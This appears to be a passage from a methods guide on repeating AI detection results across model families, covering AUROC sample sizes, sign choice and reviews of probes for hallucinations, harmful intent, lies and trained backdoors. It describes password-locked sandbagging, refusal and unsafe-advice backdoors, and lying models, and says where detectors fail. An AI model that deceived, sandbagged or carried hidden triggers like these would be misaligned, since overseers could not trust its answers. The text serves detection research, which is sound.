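Angdembay decided in advance how much data a test needs. The detectors in this study are language models fine-tuned on simulated records of office workers' computer use, and they flag days whose records they predict poorly. The result to be repeated concerns the features said to explain a flag, rather than an AUROC. Removing these features changes a detector's score more than a similar control edit does, but a small change in how similarity is measured can make the difference disappear. One test of individual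 cases required at least ten with an effect above a minimum size.

The study applied the same recipe to two other model families. For a detector based on Llama-3.2-1B, the control edit could be constructed for only 3 of 600 cases, too few for any of the planned tests. For one based on Gemma-3-1B, the test on individual cases was also uninformative, but the average effect was measurable and small. Cases also ran short within the original family. Of three further Qwen2.5-3B detectors that differed from the original only in their random seed, one repeated the result, and the other two had between three and nine usable cases. Angdembay describes these two results as uninformative rather than contrary.

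The same study also includes a test that the prediction failed. The first sample of cases from the original Qwen2.5-3B detector had enough data to test the prediction, but most cases did not behave as predicted. Angdembay recorded the verdict as inconsistent.

The team can use the Hanley–McNeil formula to set a minimum number of lies and honest answers. If the true AUROC on the new model is 0.70, 50 lies and 50 honest answers give a confidence interval of about 0.10 on either side. With 10 lies and 190 honest answers, the margin is about 0.19. If the new model rarely lies, the team should collect more lies before computing the AUROC. It should also report how many answers it excluded, because a detector that can be applied to only 3 of 600 cases is of little use, even if it classifies all three correctly.

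### Fixing the sign before the test

The team claims that lies get higher scores than honest answers, which predicts an AUROC above 0.5. If the AUROC on the second model is 0.25, that prediction was wrong, and reversing the scores to get 0.75 would not make the result a successful replication. The signal is probably real, because with 50 lies and 50 honest answers, 0.25 is more than four standard errors below 0.5. But it suggests a new hypothesis, that low scores indicate lies in this model, which can't be tested on the same data that suggested it.

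If the team could reverse any score after seeing the result, no AUROC would come out below 0.5, and even random scores would look slightly useful. With 9 positives and 184 negatives, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.58.

How the team fixes the sign of the score depends on the detector. A refitted probe gets its sign from the training labels. For semantic entropy, the sign comes from the theory that invented answers vary more. Methods such as CCS find a direction without labels and leave the sign open, so the team has to set it using training or validation answers from the new model.

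Reversing a detector's scores may improve its AUROC on one test set but lower it on another, even for the same model. For Gemma 4 E4B without a passage, reversing the semantic entropy scores would raise the AUROC from 0.339 to 0.661 on the main test set but lower it from 0.756 to 0.244 on TriviaQA.

Luo and Peng (2026), in the preprint *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, faced this choice and left their score unchanged. They studied AI agents that search documents to answer questions, and planted the correct answer in some of the documents. Their detector is meant to identify when an agent succeeded because of the planted answer. For each document the agent saw, the detector multiplies the share of the question's words that appear in the document by the share of the answer's words that do. The score is the highest of these products.

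When a single document contained the planted answer, the AUROC was 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.968 for Qwen2.5-32B. Luo and Peng then split the information between two documents, so that neither was enough on its own. The AUROC fell to 0.376 for Llama (interval 0.210 to 0.555) and 0.142 for Qwen (interval 0.040 to 0.327). Only the Qwen result is reliably below 0.5, and it is based on 12 positives. Both conditions used the same models, so the reversal came from the change in the data.

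Luo and Peng write that reversing the score after seeing this would answer "a different, post-hoc classification question". By their figures, the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen when the information is split, but only 0.032 when it is in one document. Anyone using it would need to know in advance how the answer had been planted.

In another version of the experiment, with the planted answer reworded, Qwen's AUROC was 0.189, with a bootstrap interval of 0.045 to 0.361. There were only two positives, so this is weak evidence of a reversal even though the whole interval is below 0.5. The bootstrap can only redraw the same two cases, so it can't show how different a third might have been. Luo and Peng treat the figure as purely descriptive.

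A team that finds an unexpected reversal can still state the new claim and test it on new data. Angdembay did this after the inconsistent verdict on the first sample. The revised claim covered only cases with an effect above the minimum size, and it held on a second sample.

### Five possible outcomes

The team should also decide in advance how it will classify the result. For example, it might count an AUROC above 0.80 as similar to the original 0.90, and one between 0.35 and 0.65 as too weak to matter. It can then compare the 95% interval for the new model with these limits.

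| Outcome | Position of the 95% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign, similar size | Entirely above 0.80 | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Same sign, different size | Entirely between 0.50 and 0.80, and partly above 0.65 | 0.68 (0.58–0.78) |
| No signal | Entirely between 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.50 (0.39–0.61) |
| Reversal | Entirely below 0.50, and partly below 0.35 | 0.25 (0.15–0.35) |
| Uninformative | Too wide to fit any of the above | 0.60 (0.33–0.87) |

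The first four examples assume 50 lies and 50 honest answers, and the last assumes 5 lies and 95 honest answers. The uninformative example has a higher AUROC than the one with no signal, but its interval is so wide that the true value could be close to the original result or well below 0.5. By these limits, SmolLM2's 0.519 is uninformative, and semantic entropy's 0.339 on Gemma 4 E4B is a reversal.

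If the interval for the second model runs from 0.70 to 0.88, for example, the team can report that the effect has the same direction as in the first model, but that it needs more data to say whether the signal is equally strong. The original AUROC is uncertain too, so a somewhat lower result on the second model doesn't show that its signal is weaker.

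## What happened when detection results were repeated across model families?

Some detection results barely change from one model family to another, while others weaken, disappear or reverse. Five studies from 2026 (four preprints and a workshop paper) each applied the same detectors to between four and 25 models. Results were most consistent for probes fitted to labelled hallucinations and least consistent for detectors built without examples of what they were meant to detect.

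### Hallucination probes on 25 models

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports the largest comparison, covering models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The preprint groups them into five families, but they come from only three developers. Fourteen are Qwen models, nine are Llama models and two are Mistral models. All of them processed the same texts, each ending in either a factual or an invented reply. The texts came from TruthfulQA and two dialogue collections, HaluEval and FaithDial, with 4,135 to 20,000 texts per dataset.

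The researchers fitted a linear probe to each model's activations at the last token and reported the best layer. They also tested a simpler detector, the difference of means. It subtracts the average activation vector for factual texts from the average for invented ones and scores a new text by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

| Dataset | Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
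|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Linear probe | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| TruthfulQA | Difference of means | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.815 |
| HaluEval | Linear probe | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| HaluEval | Difference of means | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.852 |
| FaithDial | Linear probe | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| FaithDial | Difference of means | 0.823 | 0.827 | 0.802 |

The linear probe's AUROC differs by at most 0.006 between the three models on any dataset, which sampling error could explain. The AUROC for the difference of means varies by up to 0.025. The two baseline probes, SAPLMA and one on compressed activations, vary by at most 0.011.

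Among the instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.936 for Llama-2 to 0.953 for Llama-3.1, so the largest gap was between two versions of Llama rather than between families. Size made more difference, since the two smallest Qwen models scored 0.865 and 0.867.

This agreement required refitting. On TruthfulQA, the best layer was layer 14 of 32 in the Llama model and layer 18 of 28 in the Qwen model. Changing the dataset reduced detection performance far more than changing the family. On Mistral-7B, probes moved to another dataset averaged 0.703, even after the researchers adapted them with 500 examples from it, while probes fitted to the new dataset from the start averaged 0.931.

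The agreement was also measured on texts that the models didn't write. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers took the difference-of-means direction from the supplied texts and applied it, without refitting, to the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477. They report no AUROC for a direction refitted to those answers, so the pilot shows that the original direction failed, but not that the model lacks a signal for its own mistakes.

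### Gradient-based detection on 11 models

Results can also agree across families when each model writes its own answers. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) tested 11 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and SmolLM families. Their detector uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the probability the model gives to a particular text.

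For each question, the researchers appended a fixed reply such as "Sure" and computed the gradient of that reply's probability at every layer. They averaged these gradients separately for questions the model had answered correctly and for questions it had answered wrongly or declined to answer. The detector measures how closely the gradient for a new question matches each average at each layer, and a small neural network uses these similarities to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The detector makes this prediction from the question alone, without using the model's own answer.

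The table gives AUROCs for correct against incorrect answers in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B | Gemma-3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SciQ | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PopQA | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The AUROCs of the Qwen, Falcon and Gemma models are within 0.02 of each other on every dataset, and SmolLM3's is 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Across all 11 models and four datasets, AUROC ranges from 0.78 to 0.86. The same method also separated questions a model answered from questions it declined. That task was much easier, and every model scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

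However, the results are more regular than they should be. Accuracy is 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points higher on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA for all 11 models. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so sampling error alone would normally make this gap vary by around a percentage point from model to model. Kamat and colleagues don't discuss this. Until someone reruns the experiment, the results are weaker evidence of agreement between families than they appear in the table.

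### Harmful intent with and without labels

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares how well fitted and label-free detectors separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same models and prompts. Its 12 models are three versions each of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, whose parameters were edited to stop it refusing requests. Versions of one model have a lot in common, so this is closer to four independent tests than to twelve.

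The fitted detectors used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The test set contained 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including some from three sources not used for fitting. The label-free detectors used no harmful examples. One used the direction in which activations for harmless prompts vary most, and another measured the angle between a prompt's activations and the average for harmless prompts.

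| Detector | Harmful examples used | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | Yes | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| Angle from a fitted direction | Yes | 0.902 | 0.989 |
| Main direction of variation | No | 0.567 | 0.760 |
| Angle from the harmless average | No | 0.511 | 0.770 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.515 | 0.667 |
| Random direction | No | 0.542 | 0.741 |

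The label-free detectors vary much more than the fitted ones, but the last row suggests they had little signal to begin with. Over the 12 models, the main direction of variation averages 0.665, a random direction 0.641, and the angle from the harmless average only 0.607.

Even these averages overstate performance, because for label-free directions the preprint reports "effective" AUROC, which replaces any value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. As explained earlier, this raises even random scores, and here it also hides reversals. The angle from the harmless average scores 0.602 on the base version of Qwen3.5 and 0.758 on the instruction-tuned version, but either value could have been below 0.5 before the replacement. These results can show that the size of the signal varies between models, but not whether the signal also reverses.

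Fitted detectors were more reliable at some layers than at others. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, both the difference of means and the optimised direction had AUROCs below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24. In the other models, they stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. The main Qwen2.5 result comes from layer 22, so a team that reused a middle layer from its Llama study might have reported a weak signal.

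The detector based on angles stayed above 0.95 throughout those layers, so the information was still present. The low scores also depended on how the researchers condensed each prompt into one vector, by taking the highest value of each activation over all its tokens. When they used only each prompt's last token in the instruction-tuned model, the optimised direction scored 0.977 at layer 14, and 0.991 at layer 12 with the prompt in chat format.

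A difference-of-means direction from the base model lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Llama. But on Gemma-3 it scored 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a refitted direction. The loss was much greater at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, with the share of harmful prompts detected falling from 75% to 18%.

Detection rates at the same strict threshold also varied between models when detectors were refitted. The optimised direction detected 71% to 89% of harmful prompts, although its AUROC varied by only 0.021.

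### A single feature for a backdoor

Someone who controls a model's training can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained several backdoors into six models, then looked for signs of the trigger in the learned features of sparse autoencoders.

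The results differ most for a backdoor listed as sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. This appears to be the backdoor described in the text as password-locking, in which the model claims to be unable to help unless the prompt contains a password. The detector must separate 100 prompts containing the password from the same prompts without it. Because the password restores normal behaviour, the positive examples are those where the model does not underperform. All 200 prompts go to the same backdoored model, so the AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector could tell that model from a clean one.

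To find candidate features, Mahmoud and colleagues ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and kept the features whose average activation changed most between the two. The table gives the AUROC of the best single feature and of two classifiers that combine several features.

| Model | Features in autoencoder | Best feature | Random forest | Support vector machine |
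|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,000 | 0.966 | 0.464 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,000 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,000 | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.823 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16,000 | 0.818 | 0.504 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16,000 | 0.549 | 0.711 | 0.727 |

Sampling error can't explain the differences between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the Llama model's lead over Qwen3-8B is more than three times its standard error, and Qwen3-8B's lead over Gemma-3-4B is more than six times. A bigger concern is that Mahmoud and colleagues don't explain how they picked the best feature. If they picked it by its AUROC on the test prompts, the reported values are too high, and models with more candidate features would have gained more. The study used autoencoders at seven layers of the Llama model, four of Gemma-3-4B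 and three of Qwen3-8B.

Gemma models also carry the signal. The best feature scored 0.848 on Gemma-3-12B, and the two classifiers reached 0.711 and 0.727 on Gemma-3-4B, so several features together carried information that the best single feature did not. Autoencoder size doesn't explain the differences between models. Ranking Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B by autoencoder size gives the same order as ranking them by score, but Qwen3-32B scored 0.908 with only 16,000 features.

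Detection isn't generally easiest on Llama-3.1-8B either. For a backdoor that makes the model produce a fixed threatening phrase, its best feature had an AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.764 on Qwen3-8B and 0.758 on Gemma-3-4B. On the sandbagging prompts, the two types of classifier for the Llama model scored 0.464 and 0.982. AUROC therefore differed more between classifiers on this one model than the best feature's AUROC differed between models.

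Backdoors also worked more reliably in some models than in others. One backdoor, which makes the model give unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a particular country, worked on 89% of triggered prompts in Qwen3-8B but only 32% in Gemma-3-4B. Researchers who repeat a measurement on a specially trained model need to check that the training worked, just as the team in the running example has to check that its second model really lied.

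### Role-play directions for detecting lies

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to detect lies without training on examples of lies. They asked a model to play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, averaged its activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. They used the resulting "persona direction" to score new answers. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B.

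The test data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that these same models had written in various situations. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. On Llama, these probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on but 0.732 on the rest. The researchers also tested the persona direction on kinds of lies it had not been fitted to.

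At each model's middle layer, the persona direction had a higher AUROC than these probes on Llama (by 0.184), Gemma (by 0.175) and Mistral (by 0.094), but a lower one on Qwen (0.453 compared with 0.559). The table shows the persona direction's average AUROC over each model's datasets, and results for a second direction.

| Detector and test | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
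| Persona direction, average over datasets | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.441 |
| Knowledge direction, average over datasets | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.515 | 0.546 |
| Knowledge direction, identically worded denials | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.585 | 0.602 |
| Upper limit for random directions, same denials | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.622 | 0.584 |

Poor role-play explains at most part of the failure on Qwen. A second model rated Qwen as fully in character in only 28% of its answers, against 68% to 96% for the other models. Al Zami and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions, which raised Qwen's share to 69%, the same as Llama's. The persona direction still scored only 0.469.

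Most of the failure came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. Without that dataset, the persona direction beat the probes on Qwen too, by 0.627 to 0.608 with the original instructions and by 0.674 to 0.608 with the new ones. A direction built only from characters who deny or admit knowledge also did better, scoring 0.679 across all the datasets. Al Zami and colleagues say they can't explain why the other characters worsen the results on Qwen.

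The success on three models also depends on the layer. The researchers tested 16 depths, and the persona direction beat the probes at all 16 on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. On Qwen, its score rose to 0.852 at one late layer. They found that layer by searching the results, so the score needs confirmation on new data, but it suggests that a different choice of layer might have changed which model counted as the exception.

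The knowledge direction follows a different pattern. The researchers built it by having an AI assistant write 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial of knowledge after every question and compared the model's activations between the two sets. The direction should therefore indicate whether the model's denial is false.

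The fairest test uses lies and honest denials with the same wording. The researchers compared the knowledge direction with 1,000 random directions and set the upper limit at the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded. The knowledge direction clearly exceeded this limit on Llama and Mistral. On Qwen it did so by only 0.018, and its 95% interval, from 0.545 to 0.655, includes the limit. On Gemma it fell below the limit, but the test included only 34 lies, too few for a firm conclusion.

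The results therefore support both directions on Llama and Mistral, but only the persona direction on Gemma. On Qwen, support for the knowledge direction is slight at best. Llama and Mistral gave different results when the researchers tested versions fine-tuned to hide that they know the user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the Llama version, slightly above the limit for random directions, but 0.440 on the Mistral version.

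### Reversals between and within families

On the hazardous-questions dataset, the persona direction had an AUROC of 0.912 for Llama and 0.187 for Qwen, an apparent reversal between families. But the 97.5th percentile for random directions on Llama's answers was 0.926. Reversing a random direction gives another random direction, so the 2.5th percentile must be about 0.07. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction on a dataset like this is therefore weak evidence that the detector has found anything to do with lying.

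The knowledge direction reversed between Llama and Gemma, and this result is harder to dismiss. On separate sets of lies and honest answers, its AUROC was 0.899 for Llama and 0.236 for Gemma. On Gemma's instructed lies in Liars' Bench, it was 0.277. A team that developed the method on Llama and used it unchanged on Gemma would have flagged mostly honest answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues report an equally clear reversal for a detector they call a defection probe. It compares activations for aligned and misaligned answers to 50 questions about the model itself, such as whether it is trying to deceive the user. They used the probe to detect the trigger of a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests.

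| Model | Defection probe | Best autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.849 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.708 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.698 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.365 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.309 | 0.851 |

Each test used 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, enough to show reliably whether each of the six defection-probe AUROCs was above or below 0.5. The two Gemma models fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so the reversal can't be a property of the Gemma family. A team that tested only Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B would probably have attributed the reversal to the family.

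A reversal can even occur within one model. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on statements that Llama-3.3-70B had processed under honest and deceptive instructions. The probe scored 0.109 on the hazardous questions at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. A team should therefore check the score at other layers of both models before attributing a reversal to the model family.

### What distinguishes the stable results?

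Comparing AUROC ranges directly can be misleading, because an AUROC close to 1 has little room to vary. One solution is to convert each AUROC to the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations, assuming that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of zero, 0.76 to about 1 and 0.92 to about 2. The table converts the lowest and highest results for some of the detectors above.

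| Detector and models | AUROC | Distance | Difference in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, difference of means (TruthfulQA, 3 models) | 0.815–0.824 | 1.27–1.32 | 0.05 |
| Hallucinations, linear probe (TruthfulQA, 3 models) | 0.937–0.943 | 2.16–2.24 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answers, gradients (TriviaQA, 4 models) | 0.81–0.85 | 1.24–1.47 | 0.22 |
| Harmful intent, optimised direction (12 models) | 0.970–0.991 | 2.66–3.35 | 0.69 |
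| Harmful intent, main direction of variation (12 models) | 0.567–0.760 | 0.24–1.00 | 0.76 |
| Refusal backdoor, defection probe (6 models) | 0.309–0.849 | −0.71–1.46 | 2.17 |
| Sandbagging, best feature (6 models) | 0.549–0.966 | 0.17–2.58 | 2.41 |

The label-free harmful-intent detector varies nine times as much as the fitted one in AUROC, but nearly the same amount when the results are expressed in standard deviations. Much of the fitted detector's apparent stability therefore comes from AUROC's upper limit of 1. This is consistent with the wide variation in how many harmful prompts the fitted detector caught at a strict threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the preprint's sign changes may have narrowed the label-free detector's range.

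The ceiling doesn't explain why the hallucination results were stable, since the difference of means was as stable at 0.82 as the linear probe was at 0.94. A more likely reason is that the researchers fitted these detectors separately for each model, using labelled examples of the target itself, so each detector could use whichever direction worked in that model, with the right sign. The persona, knowledge and defection directions came from something other than the target, such as role-play, and relied on it being related to the target in the same way in every model.

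Training on labels alone doesn't guarantee that a detector will be stable. SAPLMA uses labels, but in the replication described earlier it did much better on Gemma 4 E4B than on Qwen3.5-9B when both models answered from memory. The probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on one kind of lie also used labels and did badly on other kinds. Most of the stable detectors above were tested on the kind of data used to fit them, while the persona and knowledge directions were tested on unfamiliar data. The harmful-intent study is the main exception, because its optimised direction scored at least 0.94 on every model even for sources left out of the fitting.

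The difficulty of the target may also matter. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject matter, which any competent language model has to represent, whereas a lie and an honest denial can consist of the same words. In the hallucination study, where results were stable, every model also received identical texts, while each model in the lie-detection study wrote its own. Five studies are too few to separate these influences, because the studies with labels also tended to have easier targets and more familiar test data. A more informative experiment would fit a probe to each model's own lies, build a persona direction for the same model, and test both on the same answers in every family.

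## Why does the size of the signal depend on the model?

A detector's AUROC depends on the gap between the two classes' average scores and on how much scores vary within each class. Either can change from one model to the next, for reasons including how the models behave, how they were trained and where researchers read their activations.

### From separation to AUROC

Suppose lies have an average score of μ₁ and honest answers an average of μ₀, and that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. Draw one lie and one honest answer at random and subtract the honest answer's score from the lie's. The difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₀²). The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*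 (2023) derives the result:

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If both classes have the same standard deviation σ, the formula becomes AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance from the previous section, the gap between the means divided by σ. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d of 1.8, because 1.8/√2 is 1.27 and Φ(1.27) is 0.90. A model with half that d, because the gap between its means is smaller or its σ is larger, has an AUROC of 0.74.

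| Model | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery model | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Smaller gap | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Wider spread | 1.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The team can't use the AUROC to tell the last two cases apart. Comparing raw gaps doesn't work either, because separately fitted probes produce scores on unrelated scales. But the team can look for the source of the spread within one model. If scores vary mostly by topic, comparing lies and honest answers on the same topic will reduce the spread and raise the AUROC.

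The scores for lies and honest answers may also differ in spread. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) points out that the curve then loses its regular concave shape, which matters at strict thresholds. With equal spreads, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 finds about 30% of lies when it flags 1% of honest answers. If the lies' scores are twice as spread out as the honest answers', a detector with the same AUROC finds about 60% of lies at that 1% rate.

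The equal-spread formula fits at least one set of real results well. In the single-author preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter model's uncertainty about each next token to detect wrong answers. The value of d was 0.81 for mathematics problems and 0.07 for TruthfulQA. The formula predicts AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.52, and Liu measured 0.724 and 0.52.

### How often and how clearly the model shows the behaviour

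If a team labels answers by the instruction it gave, some labels will be wrong whenever the model doesn't comply, which can lower the measured AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of A on real lies, a share p of the answers labelled as lies are real lies, and the rest score like honest answers. The measured AUROC is then p × A + (1 − p) × 0.5. If A is 0.90 and the model lies only half the time when told to, the measured AUROC is 0.70. When the labels are right, the proportion of lies in the test set doesn't affect the expected AUROC.

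In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, those shares would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.77 and 0.82, respectively. The actual difference was larger, with probes at chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 70–80% accurate on the larger ones. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which should have removed some of the mislabelled cases. The smaller model may have argued less clearly for wrong answers, or its activations may have separated the two kinds of argument less well, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

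Better compliance doesn't always strengthen the signal. When Al Zami and colleagues rewrote their role-play instructions so that Qwen stayed in character far more often, the persona direction still scored below 0.5.

### How hard the negatives are

A detector may separate lies from confident statements of fact more easily than from honest mistakes. Its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs against each kind of honest answer, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 against confident facts and 0.74 against honest mistakes. If mistakes make up 20% of one model's honest answers and 80% of another's, the overall AUROCs are 0.87 and 0.77. The detector performs equally well on each comparison in both models, but its overall AUROC is lower for the second because more of that model's honest answers are mistakes.

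The same problem arises when the target is a wrong answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 9.6% to 64.1% for seven models on the same 500 TriviaQA questions. The weakest model's few correct answers probably came from the easiest questions, so a probe could find them partly by recognising easy questions. A stronger model also answers some harder questions correctly, and these look more like the ones it gets wrong.

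*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how much a probe gains from question difficulty in looped models, which pass a text through the same layers several times. Across all questions, activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline of answer length, token confidence and question difficulty, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer also predict correctness. If these differ between right and wrong answers in one model but not in another, a probe will have a higher AUROC on the first model even if both encode correctness equally well.

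### Post-training

Developers turn a base model, which continues a given text, into an assistant by training it further. This post-training can remove the variation that detectors based on repeated samples need. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a post-trained model and grouped the answers by word overlap. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. A detector that measures disagreement gives all of these questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.500. Uncertainty about individual tokens still had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

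Liu then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The answers all fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. To make a rough estimate of the effect on a detector, assume it has an AUROC of 0.80 on questions with varied answers, and that the collapse into one group is equally common for right and wrong answers. If a share s of the questions collapses, the overall AUROC is 0.5 + (1 − s)² × 0.30, which gives 0.79 for the base model and 0.65 for the tuned one. If wrong answers collapse more often, the AUROC can fall below 0.5, as it did for semantic entropy on Gemma 4 E4B.

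The effect varies with the developer's training recipe. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, the share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after training on preferences between answers. It was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.5% for Tulu-3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B with a different recipe. The figures also depend on how Liu grouped the answers. Grouping by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) raised the 40% to 79%. The collapse can't be the only reason detectors do badly on TruthfulQA, because token uncertainty, which doesn't need varied answers, scored just 0.52 over the full set.

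Other signals become stronger after post-training, as evaluation awareness did in the study described earlier. Boxo and colleagues' probes exceeded 90% accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model with additional reasoning training, compared with 70–80% on ordinary instruction-tuned models of at least that size.

### The layer and token position

A layer that works in one family may work badly in another, as the middle layers of Qwen2.5 did for two of the harmful-intent detectors. But the best layer can also differ between models when the choice has little effect on AUROC. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. The best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, but the choice hardly mattered because every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996 in all four models. The researchers excluded the earlier layers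 because AUROC was already above 0.98 there, and they suspected that the probes were picking up differences in the system prompts.

The best depth can also depend on the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a layer two thirds of the way through the model worked better for role-based lies and secret-keeping, but worse on some other datasets. On the hazardous-questions dataset discussed earlier, nearly all the probes scored far below 0.5, some as low as 0.12 and 0.16. A team that copies one relative depth to a new model and tests only one kind of lie could therefore mistake a poor choice of layer for a weak signal.

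Token position may have similar effects. Roy and colleagues read activations just before the first answer token and at the next four positions. In Pythia-1.4B, AUROC fell from 0.663 before the answer to 0.580 at the last position. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.630 to 0.601, and Pythia-6.9B showed no significant change. The smallest p-value was 0.012, for Pythia-1.4B. The preprint counts this as significant, but correcting for the seven models tested lowers the threshold to about 0.007, so none of the changes is significant after correction. If the changes are real, measuring at the last position would lower the AUROC of Pythia-1.4B more than that of Qwen2.5-7B.

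### How far the signal repeats output confidence

A model often assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of a wrong answer. A probe can detect this lower confidence from the activations, and its AUROC then depends on how well confidence tracks correctness in each model. Roy and colleagues compared linear probes with a simple confidence score based on the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Answers correct | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
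|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes on the five largest models, although the gaps for Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL are small enough to be sampling error. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is about three times its standard error. (The preprint's abstract gives that gap as 0.157, but the AUROCs in its table differ by 0.101.) The ranking of the models also depends on the detector. Pythia-1.4B has the highest AUROC for probes, while Pythia-6.9B has the highest for confidence. Each probe had only about 400 training answers, so more data might have narrowed the gaps.

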